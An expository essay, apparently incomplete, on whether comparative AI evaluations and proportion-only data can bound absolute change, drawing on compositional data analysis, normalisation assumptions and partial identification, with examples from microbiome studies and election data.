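# Can relative measurements bound absolute change in AI capability and safety?

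## Relative readings and the question they leave open

Evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often report how the systems compare with one another but not how well any of them did. A leaderboard may show that people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, or a developer may announce that its new model makes 30% fewer errors than its old one. Such comparisons are useful for choosing between products. They are harder to use for judging how much AI has improved, or whether it has become safer, because a comparison can stay the same while all the systems in it get better or worse.

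Suppose an evaluator gives two chatbots, A and B, the same 100 office tasks in 2025 and reports only that A completed ten more than B. In 2026, after both developers have replaced the models behind their products, the evaluator repeats the test and reports the same gap. A may have risen from 60 tasks to 75 and B from 50 to 65, A may have fallen from 60 to 45 and B from 50 to 35, or neither score may have changed. A reader who has only the gap cannot tell which of these happened.

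A *relative measurement* is a reading that stays the same when every measured thing changes by the same amount or by the same factor. The ten-task gap does not change if both chatbots gain fifteen tasks. The ratio of their errors (50 for B against 40 for A, or 1.25) does not change if both chatbots halve their errors. But halving the errors would shrink the gap to five tasks, and fifteen extra tasks each would raise the error ratio to 1.4, so it matters which comparison an evaluator chose to publish.

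An *absolute change* is the change in one stated quantity, within one system or between two, on a scale that does not depend on what else the evaluator measured. A's rise from 60 tasks to 75 would be a rise of 15 even if nobody had tested B. Under this definition, the published gap shows one absolute quantity, how many more tasks A completed than B in each year, but not how much either chatbot changed between the years. *Scale Reliant Inference* (Nixon, Letourneau and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point in its definitions for surveys that record only the proportions of a system's parts. Whether the data are sufficient depends on the question as well as on the data.

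### Absolute in which quantity?

The claim that AI has improved "in absolute terms" is vague until someone specifies which quantity increased. Several quantities could qualify, and they don't necessarily rise together.

The most familiar relative reading is the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, graded the same way at both dates. This measure is limited at both ends of its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a score of zero seldom means a model has no ability, and a score of 100% does not mean mastery. A model can keep improving after its score reaches 100%.

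Another candidate is loss on fixed text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, a model that always assigns the right piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits, and raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 1 bit. Lower loss is better, and calculating it doesn't involve any other model. The essay likens loss to reaction time in people, which psychologists can measure precisely and which correlates with intelligence but isn't proportional to it.

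A third relative measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates this "time horizon" from how long tasks take people and how often a model succeeds at them.

The number of harmful events per year depends on how much people use a model as well as on the model itself. If a new chatbot causes harm half as often per conversation as its predecessor, but people have three times as many conversations with it, the number of harmful events per year rises by half. The developer could truthfully call the new chatbot twice as safe per conversation even though it causes more harmful events per year.

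None of the four is "capability" or "safety" itself, but each is definite enough for a change in it to have a sign and a size. The essay also argues that no scale measures general capability in equal steps, though this is disputed.

### Better, a bigger step, twice as good

How much we can conclude from a number also depends on the type of scale used. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual classification of scales in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that he distinguished scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing information about the things measured. Temperature is a good example because people have measured it on several of these types of scale.

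Someone who dips a hand into three bowls of water can rank them from coldest to warmest. This ranking is an *ordinal* measurement, so the bowls could be labeled 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 50, because only the order matters. From an ordinal reading of AI models, we can tell that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

The Celsius scale is an *interval* scale. Its steps are equal, but its zero is "a matter of convention or convenience", as Stevens put it (quoted in Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)*). Warming water from 30 to 50 degrees is twice as large a step as warming it from 20 to 30. This is also true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. An interval scale of AI performance would therefore let us say whether this year's step was bigger than last year's.

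It would not support the claim "twice as good". Water at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 30. The same temperatures are 140 and 86 in Fahrenheit, a ratio of about 1.6, and roughly 333 and 303 in kelvins, a ratio of about 1.1. Only the kelvin ratio is physically meaningful, because zero kelvins is a true zero. Kelvin is a *ratio* scale, which means that only the size of its unit can be changed. Claims such as "twice as much" or "half as many" need a ratio scale.

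The level of measurement depends on the quantity being measured as well as on the number. A pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly has answered 1.5 times as many as a pupil who answers four, but as the Forum essay remarks, it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at maths. The score is a ratio measurement of correct answers, but it may be only an ordinal measurement of mathematical ability.

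Statisticians have disputed Stevens's typology for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object in particular to using it to guide the design of statistical software. This section uses it only to check whether a claim such as "twice as good" still holds after a harmless change of units, which does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

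Absolute change can be measured without a true zero. A Celsius thermometer can show that today is five degrees warmer than yesterday because its zero, though a convention, was the same on both days. An instrument that displayed only the difference in temperature between the kitchen and the bedroom could not show whether the house warmed up overnight, even with equal steps and a sound unit. An evaluation that reports only the gap between two chatbots has the same limitation, so it cannot show whether both have improved.

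### What unlimited data would settle

It is tempting to think that more testing would help. Whether it does depends on why the answer is missing.

One possible reason is sampling error. If the 100 office tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar work, the ten-task gap is partly luck. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, and the two chatbots' failures are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is about seven percentage points. More data solves this problem, since the standard error falls to about 0.7 points with 10,000 tasks.

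However many tasks the evaluator adds, a report that contains only the gap between the two chatbots will fit the year's results whether both improved or both got worse. Economists call this an *identification* problem. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps: from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and from that distribution to the quantities of interest. Identification concerns the second step. It asks whether the quantities would follow from the distribution if we knew it exactly, as if from endless observation. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, write that statistical inference is about "how" to learn from data, while identification analysis is about "what" one can learn from them.

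For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no matter. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts how they looked for assumptions strong enough to yield a single number, often knowing that these were hard to defend, because they saw no other way to proceed. The alternative is to report the *identified set*, which contains every value of a quantity that would still fit the data and the stated assumptions if the data were unlimited. The data and assumptions settle the matter if the set contains one value, and contribute nothing if it contains every value that was conceivable beforehand. Partial identification covers the cases in between, where the set is narrower than the full range but still holds more than one value.

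If graders score 90% of a model's attempts and 70% of the scored attempts succeed, the true success rate lies between 63%, if every unscored attempt failed, and 73%, if every one succeeded. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, show that without further assumptions the interval is exactly as wide as the share of unobserved outcomes. Doubling the number of attempts doesn't narrow it if graders still leave a tenth of them unscored.

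Such intervals can be too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski note that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2%. If 2% of the people contacted reply and half of those support a candidate, the candidate's support among everyone contacted is somewhere between 1% and 99%. Assuming that people who don't reply have the same preferences as those who do narrows the interval to a single value, 50%. The weaker assumption that the two groups differ by at most five points gives roughly 45% to 55%. Stronger assumptions give narrower intervals but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

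In 1954, the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed worst-case calculations for incomplete surveys, but Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. Manski answers that researchers with a wide interval should accept that they cannot conclude as much as they would like. That seems honest, but it does not make a wide interval any more helpful to someone who has to make a decision.

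Both attitudes are partly right about the two chatbots. If A leads by ten tasks on a list of 100 in both years, it must have completed between ten and 100 tasks each year, so its score could have changed by up to 90 tasks in either direction. That bound is almost useless. If A had led by 80 tasks in both years, its score could have changed by at most 20 tasks in either direction, which is a useful bound. These limits exist because no chatbot can complete fewer than zero tasks or more than 100. A model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, has no such ceiling, so if A's horizon was twice B's in both years, it could have grown or shrunk by any factor.

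### An arena vote

Much of the best-known comparative evidence about AI comes from votes. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed AI models. The visitor then votes with one of four buttons, which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Two of them pick a winner, A or B, a third declares a tie, and the fourth, "both are bad", rejects both answers. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before the reveal count towards the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

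Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula based on the difference between two models' scores. Votes for A, for B, or for a tie are all relative judgements. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data, Gostev (2026) gives the example of a request for a joke, where one joke may be better than the other even if neither is good.

Chen and colleagues describe a voter who presses the "both are bad" button when even the better answer falls below some threshold of acceptable quality. If both answers improve by the same amount and the threshold stays fixed, the voter's preference between them does not change, but the voter rejects the pair less often, so the button records an improvement that the comparison misses. But the voter's threshold may also rise, and if it rises by the same amount as the answers improve, the voter presses the same one of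 the four buttons as before.

People who consult a leaderboard, or hear that a new model is safer than its rivals, often want to know how much one system has changed in some quantity they care about. Can comparisons between systems bound that change at all? If comparisons alone cannot, what is the least we would have to measure or assume to get bounds narrow enough to use?

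## Why proportions cannot show whether amounts rose or fell

Statisticians have studied the limits of relative measurements most closely in data made of proportions, and much of that work comes from biology. To find out which bacteria live in someone's gut, a biologist usually sequences DNA from a stool sample. The machine reads several thousand fragments, a number that depends on the laboratory procedure, not on how many bacteria the gut contained. So the biologist learns each species' share of the bacteria, but not how many bacteria there are. Such data form a *composition*, a set of positive parts known only as shares of their total.

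Suppose that a gut contains only two species, A and B, and that their shares change from 50% each to 67% for A and 33% for B (two thirds and one third, rounded). The absolute quantity at issue is the number of A bacteria, and we want to know whether it rose. If the gut started with 100 units of each species, all of these outcomes fit the new shares:

| What happened | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
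| A doubled | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| B halved | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Both grew | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Both shrank | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| The total stayed the same | 133 | 67 | 200 |

In *A quantitative sequencing framework for absolute abundance measurements*, Barlow, Bogatyrev and Ismagilov (2020) consider much the same possibilities for two species whose proportions shift from 50:50 to 80:20. They conclude that relative data cannot show whether an individual species increased or decreased, or by how much.

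The shares still limit how A and B could have changed. The ratio of A to B must have doubled, so if B grew, A must have more than doubled, and if A shrank, B must have fallen by more than half.

### One missing number

An amount is a share multiplied by the total. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the change in the logarithm of an amount is the change in the logarithm of its share plus the change in the logarithm of the total. With base-2 logarithms, where +1 means a doubling and −1 a halving, the example becomes:

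- change in A = 0.415 + *T*
- change in B = −0.585 + *T*

The numbers 0.415 and −0.585 come from the shares, since A's share was multiplied by 4/3 and B's by 2/3. *T* is the change in the logarithm of the total, which nobody measured. We can call *T* the *common shift* because it is the same for both species. A's change therefore exceeds B's by exactly 1, whatever *T* is. If A doubled and B did not change, the total grew from 200 to 300, *T* is 0.585, and the two changes are 1 and 0. If both shrank as in the table, *T* is −1.415 and the changes are −1 and −2.

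Whether A's amount rose depends on how the total changed. A's amount rose if the total number of bacteria in the gut stayed above three quarters of its original level, while B's rose only if the total grew by more than half.

The shares leave only one number unknown, however many species there are. *Sparse Bayesian Partially Identified Models for Sequence Count Data* (Gu, Chiaromonte and Silverman, 2025) writes the log-changes of all the species as a list of known numbers plus one unknown number added to every entry. With a thousand species, the shares fix 999 independent differences between log-changes. Ranking species by the log-change in their shares therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the log-change in their amounts, as *QMD* (Mi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) mentions in reviewing earlier methods. But the ranking doesn't show which species grew and which shrank, so the species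 at the top may have grown the most or shrunk the least. In the extreme case, which *Robust Differential Abundance Test in Compositional Data* (Wang, 2022) uses as an example, every species doubles and no share changes.

### Shared denominators and log-ratios

Gu and colleagues trace awareness of the difficulty to the statistician Karl Pearson, who in 1897 described what he called spurious correlation between ratios. Even if three quantities X, Y and Z are unrelated, the ratios X/Z and Y/Z rise and fall together, because both are large when Z is small. If the logarithms of all three have equal variance, half of the variance in each log-ratio comes from Z, and the correlation between the log-ratios is 0.5.

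Shares also have a common denominator, the total, but this one includes the parts themselves. Dividing each amount by the total is called *closure*, and it forces the shares to sum to one. If one share rises, the sum of the others must fall equally. With two species, the correlation between their shares is −1, even if the species never interact.

Gut researchers had long reported that people with a lot of Bacteroides bacteria tend to have little Prevotella, and vice versa. In *Quantitative microbiome profiling links gut community variation to microbial load*, Vandeputte, Kathagen and colleagues (2017) counted the bacterial cells in each sample as well as sequencing them, and concluded that this trade-off was an artefact of comparing proportions instead of amounts.

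In a 1982 article and a 1986 book, the statistician John Aitchison proposed analysing compositions through the ratios between their parts. The ratio of A to B is the same whether we calculate it from amounts or from shares, because the total cancels. A *log-ratio* is the logarithm of such a ratio. The log-ratio of A to B goes from 0 to 1 in every row of the table.

With many parts, someone has to choose which one to divide by. The *centred log-ratio* avoids favouring any part by dividing each one by the geometric mean of them all (for two parts, the square root of their product). *Partial Correlations in Compositional Data Analysis* (Erb, 2019) explains how centred log-ratios and log-ratios with a single reference part can be converted into each other. At the start of the example, both species have a centred log-ratio of 0. At the end, the geometric mean of two thirds and one third is about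 0.47, so A's centred log-ratio is 0.5 and B's is −0.5. Amounts of 200 and 100 give the same two values, and so do 50 and 25.

The centred log-ratio removes the total, and with it any change that all the parts share. The values for a sample always sum to zero, so they can never show that everything grew. A's rise of 0.5 means that A grew by 41% relative to the geometric mean of the two species. Reading this as 41% growth in the amount of A assumes that the amounts went from 100 and 100 to 141 and 71, a 6% rise in the total. Comparing the raw shares and reporting that A grew by a third assumes instead that the total did not change. The data do not support either assumption about the total.

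Nixon and colleagues use an example of this kind to criticise the tradition that grew out of Aitchison's work. That tradition requires a method to return the same result when every part is multiplied by the same constant. An ecologist studying how an invasive beetle affects three plant species could meet this requirement by comparing the average centred log-ratios of forests with and without the beetle. The comparison gives exactly the right answer about how the beetle changes each plant's abundance relative to the others, but it does not show whether there are fewer plants of any species.

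### Which questions a composition can answer

Nixon and colleagues built a theory on this point, which starts by distinguishing a system, a target and a survey. The *system* is the actual amounts in each sample, which we can split into a composition and a total. They call the total the "scale", which gives scale reliant inference its name. The *target* is the quantity a researcher wants to know, written as a function of those amounts. The *survey* is the process that produced the data. A survey is compositional if unlimited data from it would determine the composition exactly but not the total. In the pure case, the data would be the same whatever the total.

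We can then sort targets by asking what happens if we fix the composition and let the total vary.

Some target quantities are *scale invariant*, meaning they do not depend on the total amount, such as the log-ratio of A to B. It rises by 1 in the example, and more sequencing would make the estimate of that increase ever more precise.

The change in the logarithm of A alone equals a known number plus *T*. Since *T* can be any number, the change can be too. Its identified set is the whole number line, which makes it *fully scale reliant*, so the shares on their own place no bound on how much A changed.

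*Partially scale reliant* targets fall between these, because the composition excludes some values but leaves more than one. Nixon and colleagues give the example of the covariance between the log-amounts of two species, A and B, which measures how far they rise and fall together across samples. It has no upper limit, because large swings in the total would move both species up and down together. Its lower limit is minus one quarter of the variance of the log-ratio of A to B. If that ratio hardly varies from sample to sample, the two species cannot be moving strongly in opposite directions, whatever the totals were.

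The two-species example also contains a partially reliant target, which is the size of the larger of the two changes, ignoring direction. The changes differ by 1, so at least one must be 0.5 or more in size. This means that at least one species grew by 41% or more, or shrank by 29% or more. Relative data alone therefore give a bound on absolute change, but they don't show which species changed by that much or in which direction.

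Nixon and colleagues use much the same argument to prove the three theorems that follow. They start by supposing that two different values of the target, such as "A doubled" and "A did not change", would lead to exactly the same distribution of data.

An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as the data accumulate. Its estimate depends only on the data, which look the same whether A doubled or did not change, so it cannot converge to the right answer in both cases. No consistent estimator exists for a partially or fully reliant target.

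An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over repeated surveys equals the true value. That average is a single number, so it cannot equal both of the values that fit the same data distribution, and every estimator of a reliant target is therefore biased. A method that assumes a constant total will still be right, by luck, about a gut whose total did stay constant. The proof leaves out such cases by assuming that even someone who knew the distribution of the data perfectly could not tell which of the values that fit it is the true one.

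The third result concerns *calibration*. A 95% confidence interval is calibrated if it contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. For a fully reliant target, any value that the procedure always leaves out might be the true one, in which case the interval would miss it every time. The only interval guaranteed to be calibrated is therefore one that contains every number, which is useless. This theorem does not extend to partially reliant targets. For example, an interval for the larger of the two changes could leave out values well below 0.5 and still be calibrated.

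The theorems cover the extreme case in which a survey carries no information about the total. Nixon and colleagues expect that real surveys nearly always carry at least a tiny amount, and they leave the theory of such surveys largely to future work. So little information would narrow the range of possible values only slightly, but in principle it could set limits on a range that otherwise has none.

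### More data, more false positives

Researchers use software that returns a single estimate for each species with a margin of error, and they rarely report that A might have changed by any amount. To produce that estimate, the software must assume a value for the common shift, usually in a normalisation step that many users regard as routine data cleaning.

Suppose A doubled, B did not change, and the software treats the total as constant. It will estimate B's change as −0.585, a fall of a third. In a small study, the standard error of that estimate might be 0.6, which gives a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 0.6. The interval includes zero, so the researcher reports no clear change in B. With a hundred times as many samples, the standard error drops to 0.06 and the interval runs from −0.70 to −0.47. The interval now excludes zero, so the researcher reports that B fell, although it did not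 change. The extra samples reduced the sampling error but not the error from assuming a constant total.

Nixon and colleagues call this "unacknowledged bias", a term from earlier work on partially identified models, and they produced it in a simulation. They simulated patients with 20 kinds of gut bacteria, gave half of them an antibiotic that reduced four of the 20, and then sampled a fixed number of bacteria from each patient, so the data no longer showed the total amount in each patient. They analysed the results with ALDEx2 and DESeq2, two popular programs for finding which species or genes differ between groups. With only 20 samples, more than 60% of the differences the programs reported were false. As the number of samples grew, that figure approached 80%, because the programs were flagging all 20 kinds and 16 of them had not changed.

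ALDEx2 uses the centred log-ratio, so it effectively calculates the change in the total from the shares and treats the answer as exact. To test whether this caused the false positives, Nixon and colleagues let the total vary around the calculated value and changed nothing else in the program. Even a little variation removed all the false positives, and the program still found three of the four real changes. This is good evidence that false certainty about the total caused the errors, at least in this simulation. They say they cannot yet predict when the problem will be serious in a real analysis.

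Ignoring the total can also hide real changes. The same team grew gut bacteria in eight laboratory vessels for two weeks and counted the cells directly with flow cytometry. Many kinds of bacteria had multiplied to fill the vessels. Of the changes found by an analysis that used the counts, ALDEx2 detected 14% and DESeq2 detected 18%. When the team resampled the data to imitate a study with 25 vessels, the tools also produced false positives, which made up 40% to 45% of the changes they reported.

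### *Lactobacillus* in mice on a ketogenic diet

In a study by Barlow and colleagues, measuring the total reversed the apparent direction of a change. They fed six mice a ketogenic diet and another six a control diet. After ten days, they sequenced the bacteria from several parts of the gut and measured the total amount of bacteria in each sample with digital PCR. Digital PCR divides a sample into thousands of tiny droplets and counts those that contain a particular gene, in this case one that all bacteria carry. They then multiplied each kind of bacteria's share by the total to get its amount in gene copies per gram.

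In the lower small intestine, mice on the ketogenic diet had less *Lactobacillus* per gram than the control mice, as Mi and colleagues point out in their analysis of the same data, even though it made up a larger share of their bacteria. Its share was larger because it had shrunk by less than the other bacteria. The common shift was −1.284, which means that the total amount of bacteria was about 41% of its level in the control mice. At that level, a kind of bacteria needs a share about 2.4 times as large to keep its amount the same, and the rise in *Lactobacillus* fell short of that. Someone with only the sequencing data would see the larger share and might wrongly conclude that the diet encourages *Lactobacillus*.

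The measured total also has errors. Barlow and colleagues estimate that their DNA extraction is accurate to within about a factor of two, so a drop to 41% in a single mouse would not be convincing. But they found lower average totals on the ketogenic diet everywhere they sampled except the stomach, and in stool the total was about 35% of the control level.

Vandeputte and colleagues found that the total density of bacteria in stool also differs up to tenfold between healthy people. *Count your blessings*, an account of the study by one of its researchers, puts the range at fiftyfold once patients are included. In the two-species example, a fall of just over a quarter in the total was enough to make A's amount fall even though its share rose. *Count your blessings* adds that counting cells does not overturn every earlier finding. When a share changes by a larger factor than the total plausibly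 could, we can safely infer that the amount changed in the same direction.

Researchers sometimes discard information about the total before they measure anything. Studies of gene activity usually compare equal weights of RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes, on the assumption that all cells contain roughly the same amount. Lovén, Orlando and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting Global Gene Expression Analysis*, warned that common assumptions like this can lead researchers to misread their data. They compared cells with low and high levels of c-Myc, a protein that raises the activity of many genes at once, and found two to three times as much RNA in the high-level cells. Xu and Zhang (2016), in *The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses*, explain how using equal weights distorts such a comparison. If each test cell has twice as much RNA as a control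 cell, the test sample contains half as many cells as the control sample. A gene that is twice as active in every test cell then appears unchanged, and an unchanged gene appears half as active. When Xu and Zhang reanalysed the c-Myc data, many of the genes that had seemed less active turned out to be more active.

Measuring a total helps only if it is the total the question is about. Nixon and colleagues point out that one researcher may care about the concentration of a bacterium in the colon and another about the number of its cells in the whole colon. Eating more wheat bran adds bulk, which can lower the concentration even if no bacteria die. A biologist who measures cells per gram can therefore tell whether *Lactobacillus* became more or less concentrated, but also needs to know how much material the gut contained to tell whether the animal was carrying more of it.

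## Normalisation assumptions and the bounds that can replace them

An assumption that supplies a value for the common shift is a *normalisation assumption*. In the two-species example, the quantity at issue is again the change in the amount of A. A's log-change is 0.415 + *T* and B's is −0.585 + *T*, and different assumptions about *T* give different answers from the same shares:

| Assumption | *T* | Amount of A | Amount of B |
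|---|---|---|---|
| The total did not change | 0 | up 33% | down 33% |
| B did not change | 0.585 | up 100% | no change |
| A did not change | −0.415 | no change | down 50% |
| The geometric mean of the amounts did not change | 0.085 | up 41% | down 29% |

In *Explicit Scale Simulation for analysis of RNA-sequencing count data with ALDEx2*, Gloor, Nixon and Silverman (2025) review the normalisations that biologists use. They observe that any of these normalisations works when the totals are similar, but when the totals differ, "all tools fail without warning".

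### A constant total

The simplest normalisation divides each count by the total count for its sample. Treating the resulting shares as if they were amounts sets *T* to zero.

*Beyond Normalization* (Nixon, Gloor and Silverman, 2024) shows that neither raw counts nor shares are enough to tell whether a drug helped or harmed a species of microbe. Suppose a machine reads 3,000 DNA fragments from an untreated community of microbes, 2,000 of them from one species, and 10,000 fragments from a community treated with a drug, 5,000 of them from the same species. The species' count is higher in the treated sample because the machine read more fragments from it, while the species' share is lower, at 50% instead of 67%. If the untreated community contained 18,000 microbes and the treated one 45,000, the species grew from 12,000 to 22,500. If the treated community contained only 14,000, the species shrank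 to 7,000.

When the total rises, the shares understate the growth of every species by the same factor. *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames* points out that researchers then miss real increases. The factor can be large. Gloor and colleagues report that the total amount of vaginal bacteria differs 10- to 100-fold between healthy women and women with bacterial vaginosis.

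### A part that did not change

If a biologist knows that the amount of B stayed the same, the whole fall in B's share must come from growth in the total. Since B's share fell by a third, the total must have grown by half, and A must have doubled.

Some studies of gene activity use "housekeeping" genes for this purpose, because cells need them constantly and probably keep them at a steady level. A more direct method is to add the same amount of something foreign to every sample. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added equal amounts of *Salinibacter ruber*, a bacterium from salt lakes, to several batches of material from mouse guts. If the bacterium's share is half as large in one batch as in another, the total in that batch must be twice as large. In AI evaluation, a model with frozen weights could serve as such a standard.

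An added standard only reveals differences that arise after someone adds it, and it brings some measurement noise of its own, as Gloor and colleagues warn. For example, if a technician adds foreign DNA after extracting DNA from a stool sample, the standard shows how much DNA was in the extract, but not how much bacterial DNA the extraction missed or how many bacteria were in the gut.

### Most parts unchanged

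Researchers who don't know which parts stayed the same often assume that most of them did. Suppose a gut contains ten equally common species, and the shares of seven fall by 20% while the shares of the other three rise by 47%. If the absolute amounts of the seven stayed the same, the total grew by 25% and the other three species grew by 83%.

The assumption works only if the unchanged species are a majority. Suppose five species' shares fall by 20% and five rise by 20%. Either group could be the unchanged one. If the first five were unchanged, the total grew by 25% and the other five grew by half. If the second five were unchanged, the total shrank by 17% and the first five shrank by a third. Wang proves that an unknown set of reference parts must include more than half of all the parts to rule out such contradictions. One species out of two is not a majority, so the assumption gives no answer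 for A and B.

In *Variation-preserving normalization unveils blind spots in gene expression profiling*, Roca, Gomes and colleagues (2017) developed a normalisation that does not assume that most genes are unchanged. They found much more variation in gene activity than researchers had believed. *The accuracy of absolute differential abundance analysis from relative count data* measured how often an analysis of relative counts correctly reported no change in parts that had not changed. The median was 90% across its data sets but only 63% in those where most parts had changed. Stricter thresholds for reporting a change raised these figures to 95% and 85%, so they reduce the errors caused by a false assumption but do not eliminate them.

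Programs can also estimate the change in the total from the shares, sometimes accurately. Mi and colleagues tested their program, QMD, on four data sets for which researchers had measured the totals. Two of these came from the mice on the ketogenic diet. In the lower small intestine, the total was 41% of the control level, and QMD estimated 42%. In stool, the total was 35% of the control level, and QMD estimated 43%. Without the measured totals, a user could not have told which estimate was more accurate.

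### A constant geometric mean

Treating centred log-ratios as if they measured amounts assumes that the average log-change is zero, so that growth in some parts exactly balances shrinkage in others.

This fails when most of the changes go in the same direction. In *Beyond Normalization*, Nixon and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on 1,600 gene variants, in which researchers exposed cells to a toxin that stops growth. Cells whose variant could remove the toxin were supposed to multiply while the rest stayed the same, so the amounts could only rise. Balancing the changes anyway implied that the total was about 265 times as high with the toxin as without it. The experiment's design supports a rise, but not one of that size.

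Some statistical methods use a mathematical constraint to impose the same balance. Gu and colleagues tested one on simulated data with 400 species, of which 20 had changed, and set it to allow 5% of its reported changes to be false. When ten species grew and ten shrank, 4% of the reported changes were false. When all 20 grew, 16% were false, and the method found fewer of the real changes.

Such methods tend to hide a common rise or fall because they use the value of *T* that makes the log-changes smallest overall. Setting the average log-change to zero minimises the sum of the squared log-changes, and setting the median to zero minimises the sum of their absolute values. If every species doubles, both methods therefore give a value of *T* that cancels the doubling.

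Averages and medians are still useful for describing relative change. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Ratios of Multi-Category Means under Preferential Sampling* (2025) suggests a smoothed median as a reference point when no single category is a natural choice, and shows that such centred quantities need weaker assumptions than uncentred ones. A researcher can report that A grew relative to the median species without assuming anything about whether the median species grew.

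### References that move together

A researcher with several candidate references can check them against each other. If the ratio between the levels of two housekeeping genes has doubled, at least one of those levels must have changed, and the researcher should stop relying on the pair.

However, the ratio also stays the same if both genes double. Wang distinguishes between the references keeping the same proportions to each other and their amounts staying the same. We can test only the first condition from the shares, because a rise in all the references together produces the same shares as a fall in everything else.

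More references help only if they tend to drift independently. Among ten reference genes, one that has drifted will stand out from the other nine. But if something raises the activity of most genes at once, as c-Myc does, all ten may rise together, leaving their ratios to one another unchanged. An added standard avoids this problem because a technician measures out its amount, so the evidence that it is constant doesn't depend on the shares.

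### What the shares bound on their own

Each of these assumptions gives an exact answer, but the answer doesn't show how much it depends on the assumption. Manski's method of partial identification starts with all the values that fit the data alone. The researcher then adds assumptions one at a time, starting with the most credible, and after each step reports the identified set, which contains the values that are still possible.

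Ideally, the reported bounds are *sharp*, meaning as narrow as the data and assumptions allow. If the bounds are valid but not sharp, the true value lies within them, but so do some values that the researcher could have ruled out.

Without any assumption about the total, the shares put no bound on the change in A or in B, but they do show that at least one of the two changed by a factor of 1.41 or more. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the largest change among any number of parts. Let *R* be the spread of the log-changes, the highest minus the lowest. Adding *T* to every log-change leaves *R* the same, so we can calculate *R* from the shares. If every log-change were strictly between −*R*/2 and *R*/2, no two could be *R* apart. At least one part must therefore have a log-change of *R*/2 or more, either up or down.

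The bound is sharp, because some value of *T* places the highest log-change at exactly *R*/2 and the lowest at exactly −*R*/2. In a larger survey, suppose one species' share quadruples, another's falls to an eighth, and all the others change by less. The spread *R* is 2 + 3 = 5, so at least one species' amount changed by a factor of 2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7 or more.

The bound is useless when everything changes together. If all the species grow a hundredfold, the spread is zero and so is the bound.

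### A limit on the total

Now suppose a biologist assumes that the total changed by at most a factor of two in either direction. A's share grew by a factor of 4/3, so its amount changed by a factor between 2/3 and 8/3. B's share changed by a factor of 2/3, so its amount changed by a factor between 1/3 and 4/3. Both intervals include 1, so A and B could each have grown or shrunk.

These intervals are sharp, because every value in them corresponds to some total that the biologist allows. But the intervals alone don't show that A's factor is always twice B's, so A cannot have grown by a factor of 8/3 while B fell to 1/3 of its original level. A report should therefore include the ratio as well as the two intervals.

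*Replacing normalizations with interval assumptions enhances differential expression and differential abundance analyses* (2025) builds assumptions of this kind into ALDEx2, one of the programs that produced many false positives in the antibiotic simulation. In the paper's tests, using an interval instead of a single value cut the false positive rate from as much as 45% to 5%, without making the program worse at finding real changes. Researchers who have measured the total can also use an interval to allow for measurement error.

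The same approach extends far beyond proportions. *Non-linear Triple Changes Estimator for Targeted Policies* (Akbari and Kiyavash, 2024) studies how policies affect groups of people, using assumptions strong enough to give an exact answer, then relaxes these one at a time. One assumption is that the distribution of each group's unobserved characteristics does not change over time. If it can shift by up to a small amount δ, the answer becomes an interval, which shrinks to the original answer when δ is zero.

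Relaxing an assumption step by step also shows a conclusion's *breakdown point*, which is the largest departure from the assumption at which the conclusion still holds. If we start by assuming a constant total, the conclusion that A rose holds as long as the total keeps more than 75% of its size, and the conclusion that B fell holds as long as the total grows by less than 50%. The conclusion that A grew relative to B has no breakdown point, because it holds for every total.

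Breakdown points are useful because readers may disagree about how much the total could have changed. A biologist who thinks a drug might have killed half the bacteria should not accept that A rose, but could accept that a species grew if its share rose eightfold.

### Early voting and the range of past elections

*Compositional Difference-in-Differences* (Boussim, 2026) deals with a missing total that, unlike the one in the gut example, nobody could have measured. Maryland and New Jersey introduced early voting before the 2008 American presidential election, and the paper examines how this affected each party's vote count and vote share. Officials counted the actual votes, but nobody can count the votes that people would have cast without early voting.

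*Difference-in-differences* is a common way to estimate what would have happened without a policy. It assumes that the places with the policy would otherwise have changed in the same way as similar places without it, here Pennsylvania and New York. For vote shares, "in the same way" cannot always mean by the same number of points. If a party's share rises by ten points in the comparison states, adding ten points where it already has 95% would give it 105% of the vote.

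Boussim's method avoids this by comparing ratios. Suppose that votes in the comparison states, in thousands, went from 100 Democratic and 100 Republican to 120 and 80, so the ratio of Democratic to Republican votes rose by half. If the states with early voting started with 50 Democratic and 150 Republican votes, the method assumes that their ratio would also have risen by half, from 1:3 to 1:2. The Democratic share would then be one third and the Republican share two thirds, but the total would be undetermined, since 60 Democratic and 120 Republican votes fit that ratio as well as 100 and 200 do.

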